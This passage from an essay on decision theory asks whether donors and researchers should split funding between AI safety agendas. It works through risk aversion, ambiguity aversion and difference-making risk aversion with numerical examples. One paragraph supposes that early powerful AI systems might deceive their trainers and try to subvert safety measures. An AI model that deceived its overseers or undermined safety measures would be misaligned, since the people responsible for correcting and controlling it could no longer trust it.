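Suppose the probability of each danger could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Whether splitting helps a giver with α = 0.75 depends on whether the two unknown probabilities are linked.

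| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Value with α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| All on B | 4.5 | 13.5 | 6.75 |
| Split, probabilities unrelated | 4.75 | 14.25 | 7.125 |
| Split, probabilities add up to 1 | 9.25 | 9.75 | 9.375 |

If the probabilities are unrelated, both could be at their lowest together, so the value of the split is halfway between the values of A and B. The giver should then put everything into A, however ambiguity-averse she is. If a high probability for one danger means a low probability for the other, the two probabilities can't both be at their lowest, and the split has a narrow range of expected values. Any giver with α above about 0.55 then prefers to split.

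An ambiguity-averse giver has a reason to split between equally good agendas only if the unknown probabilities constrain each other. This condition is stricter than the one for a risk-avoidant giver, who has a reason to split unless the agendas' dangers always occur together.

Some safety agendas may meet the condition. Suppose a giver does not know how likely early powerful AI systems are to deceive their trainers. A high probability favours AI control, which assumes that these systems will try to subvert safety measures, and a low one favours adjusting a model's outputs to match what people want. Splitting between the two would hedge against being wrong about the probability. But if the giver just knows little about two unrelated dangers, ambiguity aversion is no reason to split between them.

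Buchak's exceptions apply here too. An ambiguity-averse giver may prefer to back a single agenda if it offsets existing ambiguity in the world, or if most other givers have backed its rival. All of this concerns ambiguity about how good the world will be, not about how much difference the giver herself makes.

### Insurance with unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion and caution about risk can also conflict over whether to fund safety work at all. Buchak compares three kinds of programme: steady programmes, such as health charities, which do a little good in ordinary circumstances; existential insurance, which lowers the chance of a terrible event; and existential lottery tickets, which raise the chance of a wonderful one. AI safety research is mostly existential insurance.

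Suppose the world has a 10% chance of being worth −100, an 80% chance of being worth 0 and a 10% chance of being worth 100. The insurance moves one percentage point of probability from the terrible outcome to the middle one, the lottery ticket moves one from the middle outcome to the wonderful one, and the steady programme adds 1.25 to the value of the middle outcome. Each adds 1 to expected value, but to a giver with r(p) = p² the insurance is worth 1.81, the steady programme 1.00 and the lottery ticket 0.21. So a giver who is cautious about the world has no special reason to prefer the programme that is nearly certain to do some good.

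Suppose nobody knows whether the insurance changes the probability by nothing or by as much as two percentage points. If the giver also has α = 0.75, the insurance is worth 0.91, so she prefers the steady programme. If α = 0.7, it is worth 1.09, so she prefers the insurance. A giver with both attitudes may therefore prefer either option, depending on which attitude is stronger. Richard Pettigrew has argued that caution about risk could count against preserving humanity if a long future might be very bad.

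### Choosing on behalf of other people

Snowden thinks people may take whatever risks they like with their own lives, but that donors should not be risk averse because their choices affect other people's lives. In an earlier paper about purely altruistic donors, Snowden (2015) reached the same conclusion for one-off gifts but made an exception for giving over time, since a donor who expects to lose motivation after a run of failures may sensibly avoid risk in the short term. This exception rests on the donor's psychology, and the beneficiaries gain only because the donor keeps giving.

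Philosophers disagree about whose risk attitude should count when someone chooses for others. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2023) asks whether the chooser may use any reasonable attitude or must use a particular one. Buchak's article leaves open whether a giver should use her own attitude, that of the people she is helping, or one that is objectively right for such choices. Since most people dislike risk and ambiguity, Buchak expects many of these answers to favour caution.

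In the Global Priorities Institute lecture, Buchak defended a more definite view. When we choose for someone else, we should follow their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. Her example is an acquaintance who hurts his shoulder, and nobody knows whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and mildly relieve a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks we should choose ice for him if we don't know his preferences. If heat caused intense pain, he could complain that we took a risk he never agreed to, whereas if ice did less than heat would have done, we could reply that heat might have caused that pain.

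The lecture extends this default to future people, whose risk attitudes we cannot know. Mogensen (2024) also reads Buchak as requiring strong risk-avoidance by default when choosing for others, and *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* restates the principle for choices that affect who will exist. For ambiguity, however, Buchak tentatively concluded that the giver should be neutral, because nobody seems to have the same ground for complaint if the giver uses a middling probability instead of the most pessimistic one. On this view, the insurance in the last example is better than the steady programme.

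The shoulder example transfers poorly to the choice between agendas A and B, though it is persuasive for one person facing two treatments. Suppose each unit of good is one life saved, and everyone is equally likely to be among those saved. Backing A saves 10 people on average and splitting saves 9.5, so each person is more likely to survive if the giver backs A. Anyone who cares only about surviving therefore has a reason to prefer A, whatever their attitude to risk. Splitting reduces the variation in the total number of survivors, but no individual faces that risk.

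Buchak could reply that the total matters in its own right. Snowden points out that the order of the calculation then matters. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two strangers receives a benefit of 10. Adding up across people first gives a total of 10 whichever way the coin lands, so there is no risk. Evaluating each person's prospects first, with r(p) = p², values each stranger's 0.5 chance of 10 at 2.5, for a total of 5. The two orders can lead to different choices, so a giver who wants to respect other people's caution has to decide which is right. Buchak (2026) has since argued that making a risky choice for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens between people, which suggests that she now treats the two problems together.

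### The long run

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that if we consider each decision as part of a series of many choices, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to pick the option with the highest expected value.

Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* gives the example of a medical treatment that is equally likely to lower a patient's wellbeing by 1 unit or raise it by 2. With r(p) = p², a single treatment is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so a cautious doctor refuses it. Two independent treatments are worth −0.125, and three are worth about +0.09. For 100 patients, the expected gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is 0.04%, so a doctor who refuses each treatment on its own should accept all 100 together.

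The argument requires a rule for applying a judgment about a whole series of choices to each choice in it. The usual rule is resolute choice, which means picking the best plan for the series and then sticking to it.

Wilkinson defends risk aversion against this argument in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* He proves that, under most kinds of risk aversion, people will prefer the option with the higher expected value if the choice recurs often enough. But the number of repetitions needed can be very large. In his example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. If she values outcomes by the square root of the number of people cured, she prefers the certain cure unless she faces the choice more than about 2,540 times.

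For r(p) = p², Wilkinson puts the switch at 11 repetitions, but it comes only after roughly 320,000. Over 11 gambles, the chance of curing anyone is about 10.5%, which squaring reduces to about 1.1%, so the gambles are worth roughly 1.1 cures, compared with 11 certain ones. The correction strengthens his case, since no donor makes 320,000 comparable decisions.

Wilkinson also lists situations where caution persists anyway. If two options have equal expected value, a risk-averse person prefers the less risky one however often the choice recurs. A donor who finds two independent agendas equally promising can therefore keep splitting donations between them indefinitely. Caution also persists when the stakes of one decision are large compared with those of all the person's future decisions. Wilkinson's example is Katharine McCormick, the philanthropist who decided to fund the contraceptive pill.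 A researcher's choice of agenda is similar, because few people make it more than once or twice.

The long-run argument has a more basic problem in AI safety, because Stefánsson's bundles require independent gambles. A donor who backs agenda A every year for ten years makes ten bets on the same fact, since A's danger is either real or not. On a flat background, those ten gifts of 2 units are worth 50 in risk-weighted terms, and ten even splits are worth 58.75. Both figures are exactly ten times those for a single gift, so repeating the choice does not weaken the cautious giver's reason to split.

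## The case for spreading to be surer of making a difference

A giver who wants to be surer that she makes a difference has a reason to split her money between two agendas whenever one might succeed where the other fails. She can ignore background conditions, meaning whatever her gift doesn't affect. A giver who is instead risk-averse about how well the world goes has a reason to split only under some background conditions.

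Mustafa, the donor choosing between bednets and deworming, is in this position. In Greaves and colleagues' example, his two charities could fail for different reasons. The case for bednets is mainly that they save young children's lives, and the case for deworming is mainly that treated children spend more time at school. If the evidence about schooling is wrong, the bednets may still work, so splitting his donation could halve his risk of achieving nothing.

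Spreading more widely lowers this risk further. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a giver splits 2 units of money evenly among equally good agendas. Each agenda independently has a 0.5 chance of doing 10 units of good per unit of money. The last column uses the square root of the difference made as its score.

| Agendas funded | Expected value | Chance of doing nothing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
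| 1 | 10 | 50% | 2.24 |
| 2 | 10 | 25% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.25% | 2.99 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.4% | 3.10 |

Ten units for certain would score 3.16, so adding a second agenda brings half the improvement that spreading can offer. Real agendas are not equally good, and a giver who keeps adding weaker ones loses expected value for a shrinking benefit.

### Scoring the difference made

In the original example, where B is slightly worse than A, backing A alone scored 2.24 on the square-root scale and the even split scored 2.63. Squaring these scores converts them back into units of good, so the giver values backing A alone as much as doing 5 units of good for sure, and the even split as much as doing 6.9 units for sure.

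She does best by giving about 56% to A and 44% to B, though this is barely better than an even split. She would give B about 3% even if it did only 1 unit of good per unit of money when its danger was real, because the square-root curve is extremely steep near zero. With Buchak's method and r(p) = p², she would stop splitting evenly once B did less than two-thirds as much good as A. Difference-making risk aversion alone therefore doesn't settle how much to spread, because the answer also depends on which curve the giver chooses.

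Both methods rank her options the same way whatever the size of her gift, because giving a thousandth as much shrinks every possible difference by the same factor. So the proof that small gifts should go to one agenda does not persuade her.

The background doesn't change her choice either. In the insurance example, the giver who was cautious about how the world turns out backed only A, but a giver who applies r(p) = p² to the difference she makes splits her giving, as she would on a flat background.

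A safety agenda may backfire if it rests on a mistaken view of the threat. St Jules, who has a lot of sympathy for difference-making risk aversion, warns that almost any action might do harm in ways nobody can foresee. A giver who weighs harm heavily may therefore end up doing nothing. Suppose a grant is equally likely to do 20 units of good or 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 5, but a giver who gives harm triple weight scores it at −5 and turns it down.

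St Jules suggests a curve that flattens out for large harms as well as large benefits. If the giver scores a loss as minus the square root of its size, the grant scores 0.65, so she makes it. Her choice between A and B stays the same, because neither agenda does harm in that example.

### Acting on what a giver can know

Hayley Clatterbuck, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which studies how donors should choose between causes, has defended difference-making risk aversion on several grounds. She offers her arguments as starting points and does not claim that any is decisive.

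One argument for wanting to be surer of making a difference is practical. Givers usually know far more about the difference they make than about the total good in the world. Someone who funds bednets can roughly estimate how many deaths they prevent, but has no idea how much good the world will contain afterwards. Even a giver who wants only the best possible world might do well to choose actions that will probably help and probably won't harm. Clatterbuck compares this to a utilitarian argument for looking after family and friends. People know best what those close to them need, so everyone may be better off if each person takes care of their own circle.

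Rules like this are unreliable. Looking only at the difference one makes works badly when the background matters, just as looking after one's own circle does when that circle is already well off. Clatterbuck describes someone who needs 1,000 dollars by tomorrow to pay off a violent bookmaker. If he has 950 dollars, he should take a safe bet that will probably win him 50, but if he has 100, he should probably try a long shot. The possible winnings are the same in both cases, so he can't choose well without considering how much he already has.

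The practical argument is even weaker for AI safety. A giver can take the background into account without knowing the world's total value, as long as she knows that the world's prospects are worse if a danger is real. Anyone who funds work against that danger already believes this.

Difference-making risk aversion can also favour an option that another stochastically dominates. Clatterbuck suggests that a giver could use the rule only in cases where this can't happen. But checking for dominance requires some knowledge of the background, and the rule was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

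### Whether making a difference has value of its own

Clatterbuck's other arguments are meant to show that making a difference is valuable in itself. If it is, a giver can reasonably be risk-averse about making one, just as a saver can be about money.

She starts from common intuitions about responsibility. Sam and Pam both drive drunk, and each has a 10% chance of killing someone. Sam gets home safely, but a child runs in front of Pam's car and Pam can't stop in time. Most people judge Pam more harshly, although Sam would have hit the child too. People also tend to give more credit for doing good than for an attempt that had a good chance of succeeding but failed. Many regard killing as worse than letting die because they think it matters how a person was involved. On this view, the moral worth of a person's actions depends partly on what they cause, which gives the person a reason to avoid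 options that will probably cause nothing.

Many utilitarians reject these intuitions. The case of the drunk drivers is also an odd guide to making choices, because both drivers made the same bad decision and differed only in what happened afterwards.

The argument also seems to favour Jacinta, who jumped into the pond ahead of a better rescuer so that she could save the child herself. Clatterbuck concedes that such cases are a serious difficulty. One change she considers is to care that *someone* makes the difference, whoever it is. This would remove the reason to push in front of a better rescuer, but also the individual giver's reason to split, because another funder's success would count for as much as the giver's own.

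A giver who accepts the argument must also decide what counts as making a difference. If raising the chance of a good result is enough, money for agenda A makes a difference whenever the danger A addresses is real and the work helps at all. If the money must actually prevent a disaster, a small giver will almost never make a difference, and splitting between two agendas hardly changes that.

Another argument is that improvement may itself be valuable. Suppose Tim's life starts badly and gets steadily better, while Jim's starts happily and ends in misery. Both contain the same total happiness, but many people think Tim's is better. Clatterbuck suggests that improvement may matter in the same way for the world, so that getting better has value in addition to how good the world becomes. A benevolent giver who was risk-averse about this value would prefer actions that are likely to improve things.

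Tim's life improves compared with how it was earlier, whereas the difference a giver makes is a comparison with what would have happened without her. The two comparisons can give different results, especially in AI safety. Someone who helps prevent a catastrophe makes an enormous difference, yet the world may be no better afterwards than it was the year before. And if improvement over time is what matters, it matters just as much when other people bring it about. The argument therefore gives a reason to care about how the world's value changes over time, not about the giver's share in that change.

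### Jane and the insect farms

Greaves and colleagues describe the wish to make a difference as agent-relative, meaning that each person wants to be the one who makes it. Clatterbuck replies with a case in which people seem to have the same attitude towards someone else's choice.

Jane, a philanthropist, moves millions of dollars from programmes against child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. She thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects can feel anything, but there are so many of them that she expects to do more good this way. Many people would protest that she has almost certainly achieved nothing, when she could have been sure of helping children. They have no personal stake in Jane's record, and they don't seem to be worried about whether her life has meaning.

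Risk aversion about how well the world goes can't explain the protest. If insects do suffer, the world is much worse than it seems, so money spent on them works as insurance. But there are other explanations. The protesters may doubt that anyone can put a figure on the chance that insects feel, or they may think Jane owes something to children who relied on her.

A cleaner test would keep the odds the same and add more givers. Suppose a hundred philanthropists each back a different project, each with an independent 1% chance of success. Each philanthropist will almost certainly achieve nothing, but the chance that at least one project succeeds is 63%. Anyone who objects less to Jane after learning that she is one of this hundred cares about what the group achieves, and cares less about the difference an individual makes than it first seemed.

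Clatterbuck thinks difference-making risk aversion is more plausible for a whole community. If humanity spent all its resources on helping shrimp that could not feel, or on preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen, it would have wasted its chance to do good, along with much goodwill and effort. A community can reasonably want to avoid this.

This is a good reason for the safety field to cover several agendas, but not for each giver to do so. If other givers have already backed A, a new giver who cares about the group's combined difference should give everything to B, just like the giver in the last section who was cautious about the world. Greaves and colleagues also ask why the group should include only certain givers rather than everyone, and they suspect that widening it leads back to ordinary concern for how good the world is.

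A giver who cares about the difference she makes over her whole life can also diversify over time, by funding A one year and B the next. This spreads her giving as much as splitting it every year would. The approach suits researchers, who find it hard to work on two agendas at once, although a danger may arrive before they have time to switch.

### The appeal to a meaningful life

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who split their giving want their lives to have meaning. A donor whose money saves hundreds of children has done something significant, but one like Evie, who gives to prevent human extinction and almost certainly changes nothing, may feel that her sacrifice was pointless. A researcher who spent twenty years on a danger that turned out not to exist could feel this more strongly.

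The economist Brian Duncan described a similar motive in 2004. His "impact philanthropist" gives to make a difference, unlike people who want the good result itself or who enjoy giving. Greaves and colleagues quote him as saying that such a person "cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves".

In their own example, Jon hears of a landslide and can join the rescue. If the disaster is severe, his help will save six more people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two more and one will still die. Jon hopes it is severe, because he would save more lives. A safety researcher with the same motive would hope the danger she works on is real.

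Greaves and colleagues reply that the appeal to meaning undermines itself. Most people who want to make a difference are trying to be benevolent, and they expect benevolence to give their lives meaning. Once such a person learns that her preferences work against benevolence, she can't coherently think that acting on them makes her life more meaningful than being benevolent would.

The reply works against people who seek meaning through benevolence alone, but it has less force against a giver who openly wants both a better world and an achievement of her own. She can treat the achievement as a personal good and decide how much expected good to give up for it. In the A/B example, she would give up half a unit out of 10. Greaves and colleagues leave room for this, since they claim only that the attitude isn't benevolent and allow that other things may matter morally. A researcher deciding how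 to spend her own working life has a fair claim to make that trade, but a foundation that spends money given for other people's benefit has a much weaker one.

### How Rethink Priorities uses the attitude

Rethink Priorities has built difference-making risk aversion into its advice to donors. Its 2023 report by Laura Duffy, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, distinguishes this from aversion to the worst states of the world and from ambiguity aversion. The organization later released a Portfolio Builder Tool, which can score a whole set of donations under several theories of choice, including one that applies risk-weighted expected utility to the difference made.

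In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Alongside the fund, it released a quiz called Donor Compass that shows donors how the money would be divided under their own assumptions.

In the model described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, researchers simulate each fund's effects many times to get a range of possible results per dollar. They then convert that range into a single score using a "worldview", a set of moral and factual assumptions. A risk-neutral worldview takes the average, while a risk-averse one marks down funds that may have no effect or do harm. Because the simulations cover each fund's own effects, this risk aversion is about the difference a fund makes.

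Under the model, the same reasoning applies to animals. Helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of feeling as much pain as a human is a gamble, whereas helping one that certainly feels half as much has the same average benefit without the risk.

Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives the formulas behind the attitudes to risk. One multiplies every harm by five. Another, called "upside skeptical", gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile, then cuts it to 1% at the 99th and to zero by the 99.9th. The guide justifies this partly by distrust of optimistic estimates, which is a different motive from wanting to be sure of achieving something, since a risk-neutral giver could also distrust the estimates. The current methodology lists scepticism about extreme estimates separately from attitudes to risk.

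The choice of formula can redirect all of a donor's money. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a donor with 10 million dollars who cares only about humans, including those in the far future. On data from March 2026, this donor should give everything to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund, if they are risk-neutral. Changing only the risk setting to "upside skeptical" moves the entire sum to GiveWell. GiveWell's score falls only from 20,024 to 19,796, but the scores of the catastrophe funds, including the one for AI safety, go from hugely positive to hugely negative. Nearly all of these funds' expected value comes from rare, enormous successes, which the sceptical setting removes.

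In both cases the whole 10 million goes to one fund. The model scores each fund separately and gives each portion of money to the best one, so it leaves out the benefit of combining funds that might fail independently, which was Mustafa's reason for splitting. If a giver scored agendas A and B separately with r(p) = p², A would score 5 and B 4.5, and she would put everything into A. If she scored the whole portfolio instead, the split would score 5.875, and she would divide her money.

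The Cross-Cause Fund does spread its money, but for other reasons. According to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the model assumes that each fund has diminishing returns and combines 14 worldviews, some of which give no weight to the far future. The result depends heavily on how the model combines them. In the 10-million-dollar example, Rethink Priorities gives the sceptical worldview 80% of the weight and the risk-neutral one 20%. If each worldview directs its own share, 8 million dollars go to GiveWell and 2 million to Sentinel Bio. If the model averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because its risk-neutral score is so large that 20% of it still far exceeds GiveWell's.

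Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that its model lets a fund's effectiveness fall as the fund receives more money, but doesn't distinguish between extra money that is less likely to work and extra money that is more likely to backfire. Someone averse to risk in the difference she makes would treat these cases differently. At launch, the model included only one AI safety fund, so it couldn't help a donor choose between safety agendas. To apply her risk aversion to that choice, she would have to score whole portfolios of agendas and estimate how likely the agendas are to fail together.

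## Whether wanting to make a difference defeats the aim of doing good

Greaves and colleagues argue in *Philosophical Studies* (2024) that wanting to be surer of making a difference can conflict with pure benevolence, though most givers who want this see it as part of being benevolent. They define pure benevolence as preferring one thing to another exactly when it is better. They argue that a giver who is averse to risk about how much difference she makes will sometimes choose an option that offers the world worse prospects, and that several such givers can together make the world worse for certain.

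Wanting to make a difference does not defeat the aim of doing good unless the giver is also risk-averse about the difference she makes. The expected difference an option makes is the expected value of the world with that option minus the expected value of the background. Subtracting the same background average from every option leaves their ranking unchanged, so a giver who maximises the expected difference she makes chooses exactly as a risk-neutral giver would. If she is risk-averse, she applies a concave function to the differences, and the background no longer cancels out.

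### Swap and sweeten

In Greaves and colleagues' example "Swap and sweeten", a fair coin is tossed, and if the giver does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Her options have descriptive names in the table, and x is any amount above zero.

| Option | World, heads | World, tails | Difference, heads | Difference, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
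| Level | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sweetened swap | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

Level and Swap give the world the same prospects, an even chance of 10 or 20. They differ only in which side of the coin gives which result, and this makes nobody better or worse off, so a benevolent giver should be indifferent between them. The sweetened swap is as good as Swap on heads and better on tails. She should therefore prefer it to Swap, and also to Level.

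Comparing the two options directly leads to the same answer. Level and the sweetened swap both guarantee that the world reaches at least 10, and both give it a 50% chance of reaching at least 20. Only the sweetened swap has any chance of reaching 20 + x, so it stochastically dominates Level.

A giver who is averse to risk in the difference she makes judges the options by the last two columns. Level makes a difference of 10 for certain, while Swap averages 10 with a wide spread, so she strictly prefers Level. If her preferences don't jump when the amounts change slightly, she will still prefer Level after a small enough sweetener is added to Swap, even though the sweetened Swap dominates Level.

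She can also reject a large sweetener. On the square-root scale, Level scores 3.16 and the sweetened swap scores half the square root of 20 + x, so she prefers Level whenever x is below 20. At x = 19, she turns down a world worth 24.5 on average for one worth 15. Buchak's method with r(p) = p², applied to differences, gives the same limit, because both methods value an even chance of some amount at a quarter of it.

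The working paper gives a square-root limit of 2.5, which doesn't fit its printed example. It fits the version in the talk, where Greaves and colleagues add the sweetener on both heads and tails. With a sweetener of x, the swap then scores ½(√x + √(20 + x)), which equals Level's 3.16 when x is 2.5.

### Whether benevolence requires respect for dominance

The argument needs the premise that a purely benevolent giver never prefers a stochastically dominated option. Suppose a patient's illness is equally likely to be mild or severe. Untreated, she will live 10 more years if it is mild and die at once if it is severe. One treatment adds 10 years in either case, so she lives 20 more years or 10. The other adds nothing if the illness is mild and 21 years if it is severe, so she lives 10 more years or 21. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should take the second treatment. A doctor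 who wanted to be sure of having helped would give her the first, and she could fairly complain that he had put that wish ahead of her interests.

A giver could reply that the chances are not all that matters, because if the coin lands heads, the sweetened swap leaves the world at 10 when Level would have brought it to 20. But tails is just as likely, and the gain on tails is larger than the loss on heads. She seems to prefer Level because with the swap she would have achieved nothing on heads, which is a fact about her and not about anyone she could help.

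A better reason to resist the premise comes from Tarsney's result about wide background uncertainty, which implies that a giver who always respects stochastic dominance can be required to back long shots. Someone who finds that intolerable may want a weaker requirement, such as respect for statewise dominance, which difference-making risk aversion never violates when one person is choosing. However, her objection would be to backing long shots, which does not give her a reason to care about her own part in the result.

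### When splitting between agendas is dominated

A choice between safety agendas can have the same structure as the coin flip. Suppose that, in the two-unit example, A's danger lowers the world's value by 10 units if it is real, while B's danger does not affect the background. The table shows the world's value in each of the four equally likely states.

| Option | Both dangers real | Only A's real | Only B's real | Neither real |
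|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All on A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Even split | 19 | 10 | 19 | 10 |

Backing A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and splitting gives it an even chance of 10 or 19, so backing A dominates. The differences made are the same as in the original example, so a giver who scores them by their square root still splits, because she gets 2.63 from splitting and 2.24 from A.

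This happens only when the numbers fall in a narrow range. If A's danger lowered the world's value by less than 10 units, or by more than 11, neither option would dominate. Clatterbuck derives a similar condition for the coin example, where the sweetened swap dominates Level only if the background is better on heads than on tails by at least 10 and at most 10 + x. If the giver knew the background exactly, dominated splits would be rare.

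The giver doesn't know the background, and her uncertainty about it makes dominated choices more common. By the earlier calculation from Tarsney's example, backing A alone dominates the even split once she is uncertain enough about a background that is independent of her gift. If she then splits between A and B because she cares about the difference she herself makes, she chooses a dominated option every time.

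### Rio and Renzo

In the other argument, two givers, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. The risky project saves four lives or none, with equal probability. The two risky projects are linked so that if both go ahead, exactly one succeeds.

The table shows the total number of lives saved, net of harm, when x is 0.5.

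| | Rio chooses safe | Rio chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Renzo chooses safe** | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| **Renzo chooses risky** | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

If both choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain, compared with three if both choose the safe one. But Rio's safe project makes a difference of 1.5 for certain, which scores 1.22 on the square-root scale, while the risky one scores only 1. The same is true for Renzo, so both choose the safe one. On this scale, they would do so for any x below 1. At x = 0.9, they save the equivalent of 2.2 lives instead of 4.

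This doesn't depend on what either of them expects the other to do. Renzo's choice changes how many lives are saved in total, but not how many Rio adds. Two grantmakers at the same foundation would be in a similar position if the foundation judged each on the successes of their own grants.

One person can also make both choices. If a giver makes the first in January and the second in June, and evaluates each gift separately, she picks the safe project both times and saves three lives, although she could have been sure of saving four. If she evaluates the two gifts together, she picks the risky project both times. How much good she does depends on whether she evaluates her giving by the gift, the year or the lifetime, and her wish to make a difference doesn't determine which she should use.

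### Strong collective defeat

Benevolent people can also end up with worse results than they could have had. Greaves and colleagues give several examples about meeting for lunch. Douglas and Gustav don't mind where they eat, but each guesses wrongly where the other will go, and they miss each other. Malin and Jill both prefer curry, but each expects the other to go for pizza, so they meet for pizza. Thomas and Lél disagree about the likely consequences of eating at each place, so they work against each other even though they value those consequences the same way.

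In these cases the trouble comes from mistaken guesses, poor communication or different beliefs about the facts. Greaves and colleagues define *strong collective defeat of goodness* to leave such cases out. The definition uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would prefer to change their own choice, given what the others are doing. A group's preferences exhibit strong collective defeat if there is some joint decision where

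- everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible states of nature, and
- every Nash equilibrium is statewise dominated by some other combination of choices open to the group.

Malin and Jill's case doesn't fit this definition, because meeting for curry is also an equilibrium and nothing dominates it. They could have coordinated with a phone call. Rio and Renzo's case does fit, because their only equilibrium is for both to choose the safe option.

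Risk-neutral people who share the same beliefs and the same view of what is good can't suffer strong collective defeat. The proof is short:

1. Since they agree about probabilities and values, they all assign the same expected value to each combination of choices.
2. Take the combination with the highest expected value, and suppose everyone else plays their part in it. If one person could raise the expected value by switching, the result would be a combination better than the best one, which is impossible. So nobody wants to switch, and the combination is a Nash equilibrium.
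3. No other combination statewise dominates it. A dominating combination would be at least as good in every state and better in a state with positive probability, so its expected value would be higher.

The proof assumes only that everyone ranks the combinations in the same way and respects statewise dominance. It therefore also covers people who are equally cautious about how the world turns out, including those with the kind of caution Buchak defends. Rio and Renzo also have identical attitudes, but they apply them to different quantities, so they rank the combinations differently.

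People with different degrees of caution about the world fall outside the proof. In the paper's example, Hong is cautious about the number of lives saved and Liu is risk-neutral. A coin decides part of the result, and each chooses A or B (here just two actions, not the safety agendas). With small numbers filled in, the lives saved are:

| | Liu does A | Liu does B |
|---|---|---|
| **Hong does A** | 50 on heads, 150 on tails | 1 on heads, 201 on tails |
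| **Hong does B** | 98 for certain | 49 on heads, 149 on tails |

If Hong values outcomes by the square root of the number of lives saved, she does B whatever Liu does, because it narrows the spread in the number saved. Liu does B whatever Hong does, because it saves more lives on average. Together they save 49 or 149 lives when they could have saved 50 or 150. This is strong collective defeat, even though neither cares about making a difference personally.

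Greaves and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this case. One is to conclude that Hong or Liu isn't purely benevolent, perhaps because benevolence requires one particular attitude to risk. The other is to amend the definition so that it excludes groups whose members differ in their attitudes to risk, as it already excludes groups whose members differ in their beliefs. They acknowledge that, either way, the definition may look designed to produce the result they want. That worry is fair, but Rio and Renzo's case is different because they have the same beliefs, values and attitude to risk, and still do worse than they could.

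In the talk, Greaves raises a stronger objection. Neither Rio nor Renzo can control both choices, so it isn't obvious that either has failed in benevolence. The paper's answer is that benevolence counts as a virtue because people who have it tend to do good, and this should still be true when several people have it. Someone who judges preferences one person at a time can reject that answer, but would still have to deal with the coin example, which involves only one giver.

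### Two organisations and two agendas

Diversification can also lead to collective defeat. Suppose exactly one of two agendas, A and B, is sound, meaning that its assumptions are true. Each is equally likely to be the sound one, and only the sound one does any good. Two organisations have 2 units of money each. The first has better contacts in A, so each unit it spends would do 10 units of good in A if A is sound, and 9 in B if B is sound. For the second, the figures are 9 in A and 10 in B.

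If each organisation backs the agenda it is better at, one of them does 20 units of good and the other does none, so the total is 20 for certain. If both split evenly, one does 10 and the other 9, so the total is 19 for certain.

An organisation that scores the difference it makes by its square root prefers to split. Splitting gives it 10 or 9, which scores 3.08 on average, while specialising gives it 20 or 0, which scores 2.24. The other organisation's choice doesn't affect this calculation. So both split, and one unit of good is lost whichever agenda turns out to be sound.

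The loss is small here only because each organisation is almost as good at its weaker agenda. If each did only 2 units of good per unit of money on its weaker agenda, both would still split their money, and together they would do 12 units of good when they could have done 20.

Two organisations that are averse to risk about the world can avoid this. If the first knows that the second is backing B, specialising in A brings the total to 20 for certain. Splitting brings it to 10 if A is sound and 29 if B is, which is worse on average and riskier. So the first specialises, and the second does too for the same reason. They could still both end up splitting if they are cautious enough and each expects the other to split. Like Malin and Jill, they can avoid that by talking to each other and agreeing on the better arrangement.

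Talking to each other doesn't help two organisations that each care about the difference they make themselves. Each can promise to specialise, but when it expects the other to keep its promise, it still prefers to split its own money.

An enforceable contract might work, however, because the difference an organisation makes is measured against doing nothing. Suppose the first organisation knows that the second will split without a contract. If the first signs, the total is 20. If it does nothing, the second does 9 units of good when A is sound and 10 when B is. Signing therefore makes a difference of 11 or 10, which scores 3.24 and beats splitting alone. The second organisation can reason the same way, so both would sign. Both would then want to break the contract, so it would need real penalties. Funders rarely bind each other like this, and a benevolent pair would not need to.

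### Unknown odds

Difference-making ambiguity aversion is a preference for a well-established chance of making a difference over a chance of unknown size. It also leads to collective defeat. Greaves and colleagues show this with two urns, one containing 50 red and 50 black balls and the other containing 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball from each urn, and Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10 + x lives.

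If both bet on the same urn, exactly one of them wins. Together they are certain to save 10 lives with the known urn, or to do 10 + x lives' worth of good with the unknown one. But if each thinks the chance of winning on the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, and x = 0.5, then under the α-maximin rule described earlier each prefers the known urn when α is above about 0.62. With a wider range of 25% to 75% and α = 0.75, each prefers the known urn for any x below about 3.3. Together they would then pass up as much as a third more good, even though the total is certain with either urn.

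The two organisations give the same result. If the probability that A is the sound agenda could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, an organisation with α = 0.75 values specialising at 7.5 and splitting at 9.375. Both therefore split, and together they do 19 units of good when they could have done 20.

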